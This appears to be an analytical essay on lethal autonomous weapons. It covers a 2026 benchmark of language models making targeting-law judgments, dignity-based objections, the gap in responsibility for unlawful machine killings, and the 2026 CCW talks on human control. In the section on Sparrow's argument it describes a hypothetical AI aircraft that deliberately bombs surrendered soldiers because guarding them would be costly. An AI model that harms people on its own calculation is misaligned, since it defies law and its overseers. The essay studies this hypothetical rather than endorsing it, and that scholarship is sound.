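This score covers tactics, such as choosing the right targets and protecting one's own troops, so the fall does not mean that the model broke the law more often. But the way the models failed is a bad sign for civilians. When the scenario no longer included civilians' locations, the models often compared only the number of troops on each side. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. Legally, doubt about whether someone is a civilian should protect that person, but a program that ignores one of two conflicting reports discards that doubt. Some experts cited by Human Rights Watch in 2012 had expected a similar problem, warning that a robot's incomplete understanding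 of its surroundings would lead to "faulty behavior".

Even with complete information, Claude's decision quality was 0.94 in open country or desert and 0.80 in towns. The conflicting reports imitate only one kind of deception. An inflatable tank or a launcher disguised as a farm lorry fools the sensor, and a program that reasons perfectly from the false data will still attack the wrong target.

The software must also fit into the weapon. The models that scored above 75% run in data centres. Li and colleagues ran the three small models on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for a computer that troops could carry, and each decision took about half a minute. Compressing the models cut this to 17 to 20 seconds, but their legal compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Two of the three models dated from 2024, and small models are improving, so this limit may not last.

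A drone with a working radio link could consult a large model in a data centre, but it could also consult a person. The best reason for letting it decide alone is that jamming has cut the link, and then it can use only the smaller model on board. For now, this limit weakens the military case for leaving legal judgments to a drone.

None of these results comes from combat. Armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets in combat, but that does not show how often the weapons are wrong. To calculate an error rate from the reported V2U attack of May 2025, an observer would need to know what the drones were looking for and how many other groups they had rightly left alone. A statement that Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted a year after its report has held up better than Noel Sharkey's forecast. It cited an "absence of clear scientific evidence" that robots could identify targets accurately,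 understand a situation or make decisions about proportionate force. There is now evidence that machines can do part of this in a benchmark of written scenarios, but that does not show that a weapon can do it in a war.

### The argument from dignity

One speaker in a *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) said these weapons are horrifying because machines have their own ideas about whom to harm, humans have no role in the decision, and the machines don't know enough to be accurate. Better software addresses the lack of knowledge but does not give humans a role in the decision.

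Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Noel Sharkey, distinguishes whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from whether it should make them at all. He rejects the idea that a robot is more ethical than a soldier if it makes fewer mistakes. In his view, the law of war demands a certain result and also requires people to consider the lives they may take, which a machine does not do by sorting fighters from civilians.

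Asaro compares this with justice in court. Due process gives people the right to question a rule and how it applies to them, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that reached the same verdicts as a good judge would still deny them these rights. Asaro therefore holds that "no measure of performance" would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human in such decisions. He concludes that morality, justice, the law and respect for human dignity all rule out letting a machine decide to kill someone.

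Christof Heyns made dignity one of four concerns in his 2013 report to the United Nations. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's summary of the report, dignity requires that humans make any decision to end a human life. Heyns also thought that machines lacked "human judgment, common sense, appreciation of the larger picture", but his objection based on dignity did not depend on this. In a 2017 article, he asked whether giving robots power over life and death was not "an affront to human dignity". He argued that the person targeted becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. He added that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose dignity, because they give up the chance to act as moral beings.

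These arguments rest partly on the duties of those who kill and partly on the rights of those who are killed. The argument from duty distinguishes autonomous weapons from most others more clearly than the argument from rights does. A pilot who bombs a barracks after careful thought may have fulfilled the duty to deliberate, but the soldiers inside had no more chance to plead for their lives than a robot's victims would.

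Advances in AI have not ended the moral objection. In August, the Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) carried a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

### Doubts about dignity, and replies

In 2016, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher accepted that autonomous weapons pose many dangers but criticized "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity". He held that dignity belongs to individuals, not to humanity as a whole, and implies a small set of basic rights. These include not being severely humiliated, having a minimum of freedom and quality of life, and not being treated merely as a means to other people's ends. An autonomous weapon can violate these rights, for instance by making civilians live in constant dread of an attack they can neither predict nor understand, but a remotely piloted drone can cause the same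 dread. Birnbacher did not accept that a victim is humiliated simply because a machine made the decision.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reviewed this dispute in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She supports a ban and thinks autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but she warns campaigners against relying on that argument alone. People disagree about what dignity means. Some regard it as a right and others as the basis of all rights, and ideas of it vary between cultures and periods. It is also unclear whether autonomous weapons violate dignity more than other weapons do. If all killing in war violates dignity, so does killing with a rifle. If the violation lies in extreme suffering, chemical and nuclear weapons are at least as bad. Only the view that a machine must not take a life it cannot value applies specifically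 to autonomous weapons.

Supporters of the dignity argument can answer some of these objections. Birnbacher's point about individuals does not defeat the argument, because supporters can argue that each decision by a machine to kill wrongs the particular person killed, without mentioning humanity as a whole. Disagreement about what dignity means has not made the concept useless in law, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Germany's constitution both appeal to it. An autonomous weapon can also violate dignity even if other weapons do too.

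That last answer is not enough to justify a special treaty. Supporters need to identify something that autonomous weapons do and artillery does not. Their most promising argument is Asaro's, that there is a duty to consider the lives at stake. It can be made without the word "dignity", and it explains why the process matters even when the result is the same. Its weakness is that it leaves open whether the person who launches the weapon can fulfil the duty by considering those lives in general terms. Definitions of meaningful human control disagree on the same question.

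A future machine might also be autonomous in the strongest sense that *Robots and Respect* describes, which would make it a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions. Such a machine would overcome the objection that only a moral agent may decide to kill, but not the objection that only a human may. The 2026 benchmarks do not affect this part of the argument, because scoring well on legal questions does not make a program a moral agent.

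Amanda Sharkey found the limits of machines the most convincing reason for a ban, but part of that case has held up less well than the argument she doubted. She argued that machines could not reliably tell civilians from fighters because nobody could write rules that would always do so. Language models learn from examples and do not need such rules. Her other reason, that machines lack awareness of the situation around them, fits the 2026 results better, since even the best model did badly when reports were missing or contradictory.

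### What would survive a more accurate machine

Suppose that tests showed an autonomous weapon making fewer errors than soldiers. The main arguments for a ban would fare differently:

| Argument for a ban | If the machine makes fewer errors than soldiers |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot obey the rules of distinction and proportionality | Largely fails, but only for the tasks and surroundings in the tests |
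| Machines lack compassion | Partly survives: a machine could make no legal errors and still shoot an armed child whom a soldier would spare |
| Rulers could use machines against their own people | Survives: an accurate machine still follows orders |
| Leaders would go to war more readily | Survives, and may grow stronger, because better weapons are more tempting |
| Opposing machines could interact unpredictably and speed up a war beyond human control | Survives, even if each machine works as designed |
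| Nobody would answer for an unlawful death | Survives for each such death, though there would be fewer |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | Survives unchanged for anyone who accepted it before |

The objection of principle would remain even if the machines improved, but it mainly concerns weapons that attack people. It therefore supports the later treaty proposal of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots better than the 2012 call for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons.

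However, holding to the principle could now lead to more deaths. If soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians and a machine would wrongly kill 10, then insisting on soldiers means 10 more people die. It would be hard to tell their families that the soldiers' deliberation made up for those deaths.

Asaro answers that armies should use the better machine as an adviser. A person who can only approve or refuse the machine's proposals cannot add a wrongful attack, and even an operator who catches one mistake in ten would reduce the machine's 10 wrongful attacks to nine. The review takes time, and the operator may wrongly refuse some lawful targets. A low error rate is therefore not enough reason to remove the person who approves the attacks. An army would have to justify that by speed, jamming or a shortage of crews. Asaro's answer fails if the machine is also good at advising against attacks and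 people can overrule it, because they could then add mistakes of their own.

### How to measure errors against soldiers

In 2012, Asaro objected that there was no agreed way to measure whether a machine met the law's requirements. For the requirement of distinction, a fair comparison with soldiers is possible in principle. An army could stage exercises with actors, vehicles and decoys whose true status the organisers know, and give soldiers and machines the same sensor data and the same time to decide. The soldiers should be out of danger, because, as Asaro points out, remote control can already keep them safe while leaving the decision to them. The organisers would count lawful targets missed as well as wrongful attacks, because counting only wrongful attacks would give a perfect score to a weapon that never fired. An opposing team would try to deceive both the soldiers and the machines,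 and some exercises would use places and tactics that the developers had never seen.

A low error rate can still mean many wrongful attacks. For example, an area might contain 1,000 civilian lorries and 10 rocket launchers that look like them. If soldiers recognise 8 of the launchers but mistake 2% of the lorries for launchers, they attack 8 launchers and 20 lorries. A machine that recognises 9 launchers and mistakes only 1% of the lorries attacks 9 launchers and 10 lorries. The machine misses fewer launchers and attacks fewer lorries than the soldiers do, yet more than half of its attacks hit civilian lorries. Outperforming soldiers doesn't make its attacks lawful, and neither the soldiers nor the machine should fire in this area.

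Rare errors also take many trials to measure. If a machine makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. A perfect score on 136 scenarios would only show that the rate was probably below 2.2%. To show that it was below one in 1,000, a machine would need about 3,000 trials without an error, and the army would need to know the soldiers' rate just as precisely. The trials would also have to resemble the actual war, because 3,000 successes in a desert are weak evidence of how the machine would perform in a town.

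Machines with a lower error rate could still make more wrongful attacks if they let an army attack more often. An army that makes 1,000 attacks with soldiers who are wrong 2% of the time makes 20 wrongful attacks. If cheap machines that are wrong 1% of the time let it make 10,000 attacks, it makes 100 wrongful attacks. Machines that share the same software can also share the same fault, so an enemy who finds a decoy that works on one drone can use it against all of them, while a trick that deceives one patrol of soldiers may not deceive the next.

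Proportionality is harder to measure because there is no correct answer to compare with. Li and colleagues had legal experts turn the rule into a checklist based on earlier cases, which makes scoring possible but leaves out whatever the experts could not write down. Researchers could instead give the same cases to a machine and a large panel of experienced commanders, then have other commanders rate the answers without knowing which came from the machine. If the raters found the machine's answers reasonable more often than the panel's, Human Rights Watch's claim that a machine cannot make this judgment would be very hard to defend. The result would not affect Asaro's objection, because he never claimed that the machine would give worse answers.

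## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

Even a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would kill some people unlawfully. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that nobody could be held responsible for these deaths, a problem known as the responsibility gap or accountability gap. In its press release for *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that the gap would weaken deterrence and deny victims "meaningful retributive justice".

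Suppose that 95 minutes after launch, the loitering munition over farmland mistakes a long country bus for a rocket launcher, dives into it and kills 22 passengers. No person chose the bus as a target. The commander never saw it, and the programmers had never heard of the road.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, above all those of civilians, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who did the killing and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but thinks it is unethical to use a weapon when typically nobody can be blamed for the deaths it causes.

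Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

- *The programmers* may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it has also learned from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
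- *The commander* can answer for artillery shells that land off target, having accepted that risk. But if the machine really chooses its targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does.
- *The machine* cannot be punished unless it can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine that could do so would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

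When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, an army must either hold no one responsible or punish an officer for something the officer could not control. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but too immature to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument does not fit the bus case well. The munition only matches shapes and has no reasons of its own, and Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that can go astray. On his own account, then, the commander can be held responsible for the strike on the bus. His argument applies to more independent machines, but *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects it even for those machines and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

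The comparison with child soldiers also suggests a way to hold someone responsible. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what each child did. States could likewise make it a crime to deploy a weapon whose behaviour nobody can adequately predict. The officer would then be responsible for the decision to deploy it, which he or she did control.

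In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose instead that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Consent would make punishment less unfair to that person. But criminal courts punish people for what they did and intended, so volunteering to take the blame would not make that person guilty.

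### The commander

A war crime requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. A commander who sent the munition to kill bus passengers would be guilty, whatever the machine did on the way. International tribunals have also convicted people who acted recklessly, meaning they knew of a risk and accepted it. The International Criminal Court's statute is normally stricter, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events".

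In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof regards intent and recklessness as the easy cases. If trials had shown that the munition mistook one bus in five for a launcher, and the commander knew that buses used the road, a court could find her reckless. In the hard case, the munition had performed well in trials, the commander had good reason to think the road was closed, and an unknown fault caused the strike. Crootof concludes that nobody can or should then be convicted of a war crime.

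Lawyers have also considered *command responsibility*, under which superiors are guilty if they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) finds four obstacles to applying this doctrine to autonomous weapons:

1. The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine has no guilty mind.
2. The commander must have had alarming information. It is unclear whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same software.
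3. The commander must have been able to prevent or punish the act. Nobody can punish a robot, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. The commander must have had effective control, which a broken radio link could remove.

The bus case fails at the first step, but the doctrine may be the wrong one to apply, because a munition is a weapon and not a subordinate. A court can try an officer for ordering a howitzer to fire without first finding that the howitzer committed a crime. The lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Crootof cites, thinks a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility. Schmitt and Thurnher also hold that a commander who orders the use of such a weapon in the wrong place is already answerable. Treating the commander as directly responsible removes most of the four obstacles, but a court would still need to find intent or recklessness.

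Human Rights Watch argues that a soldier who commits a crime can be tried even if the commander had no warning, whereas a robot could commit the same act repeatedly before any human had a duty to stop it. This is true of murder, but a soldier who honestly and reasonably mistook the bus for a launcher would not be a criminal either. Using machines instead of soldiers leaves fewer people to prosecute, but machines also don't act out of the malice that would have made those soldiers guilty.

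States could make negligence enough for criminal liability, as the Netherlands and Azerbaijan have done for some war crimes. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. This seems exaggerated, since American military law already punishes culpably negligent killing. A narrow offence, such as launching an autonomous weapon without reading its test results, would not make every commander a criminal.

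### The programmer, the manufacturer and the robot

A programmer who secretly programmed an autonomous weapon to target buses would be guilty of a crime. If the programmer had no such intent, the victims' families would have to bring a civil suit. *Mind the Gap* examines their chances mainly under American law, which is unusually favorable to plaintiffs.

People who sued the US government or a weapons contractor over an unlawful killing would probably lose. The government is immune from claims about policy decisions, combat and events abroad. A contractor is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not conceal a known danger. Contractors share the government's immunity for combat. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers could not sue the United States or the manufacturer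 of the ship's air-defence system.

Even without these immunities, the families would have to prove a defect. A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its design, as when a car's steering seizes up. According to Human Rights Watch, courts do not seem to have applied this concept to software. A civilian's death also does not prove that a weapon malfunctioned, because the law of war permits some incidental deaths. To prove a *design defect*, the families would usually have to show that the design's risks outweigh its benefits, often by pointing to a safer alternative. They would need experts to show that better recognition software was available, and the government might keep the existing software secret.

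These obstacles are serious, but autonomy creates only some of them. The immunities would protect the manufacturer of an ordinary missile just as well.

Putting the robot on trial would achieve little. International courts try only human beings, and a machine cannot fear or understand punishment. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued that robots could be punished much as corporations are. But a fine on a company hurts its owners, and the state would pay any fine on a military robot.

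### Making the state pay

Human Rights Watch concedes that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no guilty individual is identified. If they violate international law, it must make full reparation, for instance by paying compensation. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, without deciding exactly who had fired the missile. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but the same reasoning could apply to one. Enforcement can be weak, however, as in this case, because Russia had left the court's system in 2022.

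Crootof wants states to recognise "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state must pay even if nobody committed a crime. For autonomous weapons, she proposes strict liability, under which victims need not prove that anyone was careless. The families of the bus passengers would then not have to find the mistake in the software.

Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less. Suppose an air force flies 1,000 missions a year, each with a 0.5% chance of an unlawful strike that does $4 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If the air force took reasonable care, it would owe nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it would expect to owe $20 million a year, and $40 million if it doubled its missions.

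Some states might accept this, because paying compensation is easier than admitting a crime. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case over the airliner, without admitting fault. Getting states into court is harder. Crootof suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on behalf of victims, but powerful states would have to agree to it.

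In a later article with the same title, Crootof (2022) extends the proposal to lawful acts that harm civilians. The difference matters because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake violates the law of war at all. The likely results for the bus are as follows:

| Why the bus was hit | Commander's criminal guilt | State's duty to pay now | Under the 2016 proposal | Under the 2022 proposal |
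|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander wanted to kill the passengers | Guilty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She knew of a high risk and accepted it | Guilty if recklessness is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unknown fault, despite good tests and precautions | Not guilty | Disputed | Only if the strike counts as a serious violation | Yes |
| It was passing a real launcher, and the expected civilian harm was not excessive | Not guilty | No | No | Yes |

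Human Rights Watch rejects compensation without fault because it assigns no moral blame and does little to deter. The objection about blame is sound, since a payment will not satisfy families who want someone condemned. But in the third row there may be nobody who deserves condemnation, and the families would at least receive compensation and an acknowledgement that the state caused the deaths.

### Blaming the person at the screen

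An army might try to close the gap by having an operator approve each attack. Suppose the munition had sent a picture of the bus labelled "launcher", and an operator with eight seconds to decide had approved the attack. A person would then have chosen the target, but if she honestly believed the label, she did not intend to kill civilians, and a court might not find her reckless either. As Crootof points out, a war crime requires a guilty mind, and human control does not by itself guarantee one.

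An operator might be blamed even for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash, because they absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence liability.

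At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water and relied on a misleading reading from another tank. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error".

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might be charged. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had examined whether she was watching her phone, so she may have deserved some blame, but she had little influence over the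 car's design.

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator, as it did in the 1980s when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before it became widely known. An army that wanted to treat its operators fairly would therefore keep detailed records and investigate before blaming anyone.

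Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to act as an "accountability attractor", but an operator who merely approves a target can be blamed without anyone being legally responsible. Blaming her for a wrong target is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to refuse it. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control require much the same, so an army that fails to meet them also weakens its case for blaming the operator.

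### A gap in the law or in the proof?

If someone acted with intent or recklessness, the law already allows a conviction, but the case may be hard to prove. Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame one another, but Crootof replies that courts regularly resolve such disputes. Records of what the weapon detected and what its users knew about its faults would help prosecutors. These records would not always explain why a neural network classified a bus as a launcher, but a prosecutor mainly needs to show what the commander knew about the risk.

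An autonomous weapon can kill unlawfully without anyone being guilty of a crime, and in such cases better evidence would only confirm that nobody was guilty. The same gap in criminal law exists when a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a house. Autonomous weapons could make the gap much larger, because they allow more attacks in which no human has looked at the target. This is a good reason for strict liability and for making reckless or negligent deployment a crime. It supports a ban only if states refuse to adopt such rules, which they may well do.

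Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* cites the use of these weapons in the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence of a serious gap in international criminal law. Their use alone does not show that the gap exists. Showing that would require a case in which investigators knew what had happened but still could not convict anyone who deserved it, and no such case seems to have reached a court.

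Responsibility for the 2026 strike on the school in Minab remains just as unsettled, although nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon carried it out. The law of state responsibility already covers such a strike, but the families lack a published account of who knew what and a court that can hold the United States accountable.

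## What governments have agreed about human control

Governments broadly accept that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but have agreed on little about what that control involves. Their most detailed common statement is a report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus in September 2026. The report is not binding on any state, and in the last days of negotiation, negotiators removed several provisions that had specified what human control means.

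### From the first meeting to a draft text

The CCW parties first discussed the subject at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014, where they made no decisions. The formal group began work in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also state that people and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States helped to draft the principles and has cited them ever since. A government could accept all eleven and still maintain that a strike needs no human involvement beyond that of the weapon's designers and mission planners.

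Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group during its 2024–2026 mandate and introduced a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised as the talks went on. An early version, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". "Context-appropriate" means that the amount of control can vary with the circumstances, so a weapon used over a town could require more control than one used over the open sea. In March 2026, in den Bosch was pressing delegations to move faster, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

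### The draft of December 2025

That prohibition does not appear in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. (LAWS is the diplomats' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The December draft states instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

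- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it may make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
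- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A list of things that states should do is weaker than a ban on weapons that lack human control, so some of the retreat that newspapers reported in September 2026 had already happened by December 2025.

The December draft kept some firm prohibitions. The most important for human control forbids using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

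The commander who released a loitering munition over farmland for two hours could satisfy much of this draft. She fixed the target type, the area and the time, and the munition makes only one attack. A timer that destroys it after two hours could make up for the missing radio link, because the draft joins these two safeguards with "and/or". Of the draft's provisions, her attack is most likely to breach the prohibition on unforeseeable effects if she cannot foresee whether the munition will dive at a launcher in a field or one beside a house in a village.

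### The last week of negotiations

The group's final session opened on 31 August 2026. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its position on the draft.

On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised text and explained it paragraph by paragraph, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. He had kept another paragraph but added explanations of its terms, which some delegations did not recognise as part of the law of war.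 Switzerland called the text a possible "landing zone" and warned that any further deletion could jeopardise the whole package. Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable.

More deletions followed anyway. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a *Washington Post* account of a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and small delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the revisions were made in the final 15 hours.

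The *Post* relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, but public statements support its main points. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

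A South Korean weekly compared the final report with the draft of June 2026. Its findings, in Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), and those of Human Rights Watch give this picture:

| Provision | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control needed for lawful use | "Human judgement and control" | Kept, as "control and human judgement" |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Deleted |
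| No manufacture, acquisition or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Deleted |
| Limit on the number of attacks a weapon makes by itself | Included | Deleted |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Included | Deleted |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Deleted |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent, but included by June 2026 | Deleted |

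According to Hankyoreh 21, the rule that a weapon may not change its mission parameters without a human was also deleted. However, Türkiye was still giving its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters on the last afternoon, so if the rule was removed completely, that happened in the final few hours.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Of these deletions, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects probably matters most for human control. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States objected that another paragraph already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing law and had long been in the draft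 without any delegation questioning it. The ICRC's working paper for the session (2026) had also described the ban as putting the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

Israel has a point about the wording, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks by means whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, but does not mention anticipating those effects. However, the user of an autonomous weapon has to set the limits before knowing what it will attack, and can sensibly limit only the effects they can foresee. Anticipation therefore matters more for a munition that searches for two hours than for a shell that lands within a minute. The general rules on indiscriminate attacks still bind the commander in the farmland example, but her critics can no longer cite an agreed sentence that applies those rules to her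 kind of weapon.

The December draft had no language on predictability. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation in January 2026 where observers pointed this out. By June the draft required states to be able to sufficiently predict, rely on, trace and explain an autonomous weapon's operation. Russia, India and Israel then objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear.

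A representative of the University of Nottingham answered on 3 September that engineers in AI and robotics already used these terms, and defined them. Predictability meant reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions. Explainability meant understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance. Traceability meant recording and preserving its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct what had happened. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, because people who understand how a system reaches a result can look for its biases.

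None of the four terms appears in the final report. According to in den Bosch's presentation of it in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report still requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement overlaps with predictability and explainability. It does not replace traceability, because an officer can have a good understanding of a weapon before launch without keeping any record of what its sensors detected, and an investigator would need that record to establish why a munition dived at a bus. Moon Ah-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group, who followed the session in Geneva, said that the deletion left a weaker basis for finding out what had gone wrong in an accident.

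Tan notes that several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive resemble those deleted in Geneva, so the United States already accepts similar rules for itself. By late September the government had not published the updated directive that President Trump had ordered.

### What remains of the control requirement

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also relaying the *Post*, carried the most alarming claim in the press, that the two countries had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft contained no rule that a person must review each target before a strike. Its nearest provision called for a human to assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and a commander could do that before launch. A duty to review every target would have prohibited the weapons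 the draft was meant to regulate, since they attack without an operator's intervention. A later draft may have gone further, but more likely the press reports described a looser duty of human assessment as if it applied to every target.

The report kept the general requirement of control. In den Bosch said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. In a statement of 1 September, Human Rights Watch had supported the draft's emphasis on the role of humans, and it later counted the requirement among the report's positive elements.

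The change in word order was one of the most contested points of the session. Pakistan had explained the original phrase in September 2025. It described *human judgement* as deciding the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It described *human control* as the ability to act on those decisions by starting or stopping an attack or changing its method or target. Pakistan, Portugal and others feared that "control and human judgement" could mean that a human judges while the machine controls itself.

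That reading is strained, because a machine's control over itself would hardly show that a person was using it lawfully. But the reading would be useful to a government that had sold or bought a weapon without a radio link. The government could point to the judgement someone made beforehand and the software that kept the weapon within its limits. If the phrase were still "human judgement and control", it would have to explain how a person could act on a change of mind after launch, or why nobody needed to.

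The press was therefore right that the negotiators weakened the control requirement. States still agree that lawful use requires control and human judgement, but they have dropped several of the tests an outsider could have used to decide whether a particular weapon met the requirement. Türkiye went further and stated for the record that the references to control create no legal standards beyond existing law.

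### Direct and indirect control

Part of this dispute is about when a person must exercise control. Under *direct control*, a person judges each attack as it happens and can stop it. Under *indirect control*, a person sets limits beforehand, such as the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon attacks within them by itself. Delegations received three questions about this distinction from In den Bosch before an online consultation on 28 May 2025. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, describes the consultation.

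Human Rights Watch insists on meaningful human control, and called the need for it "urgent" after the September session, but it doesn't require direct control in every case. The treaty it has campaigned for would regulate most weapons that attack objects instead of banning them, so the group accepts indirect control over attacks on objects, within strict limits. It rejects autonomous attacks on people under either kind of control.

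The ICRC's answer is similar but more detailed. It praised the draft's specific measures on human judgement and control as practical guidance for operations. The ICRC's (2026) summary of its position also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives "by nature", which would include a rocket launcher or a tank but not a civilian lorry carrying troops. This restriction makes indirect control easier to justify, because a tank is still a military objective when the munition reaches it an hour after launch, whereas the lorry may have dropped off the troops and picked up farm workers. The restriction does not protect civilians who are near the tank when it is hit.

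The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas, including "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. Its own directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which people can exercise while planning an operation. This position allows for some new rules. The United States and ten other countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, submitted draft articles on prohibitions and other regulatory measures, which are listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles were based on international humanitarian law, so they fit the American view that existing law supplies the standard.

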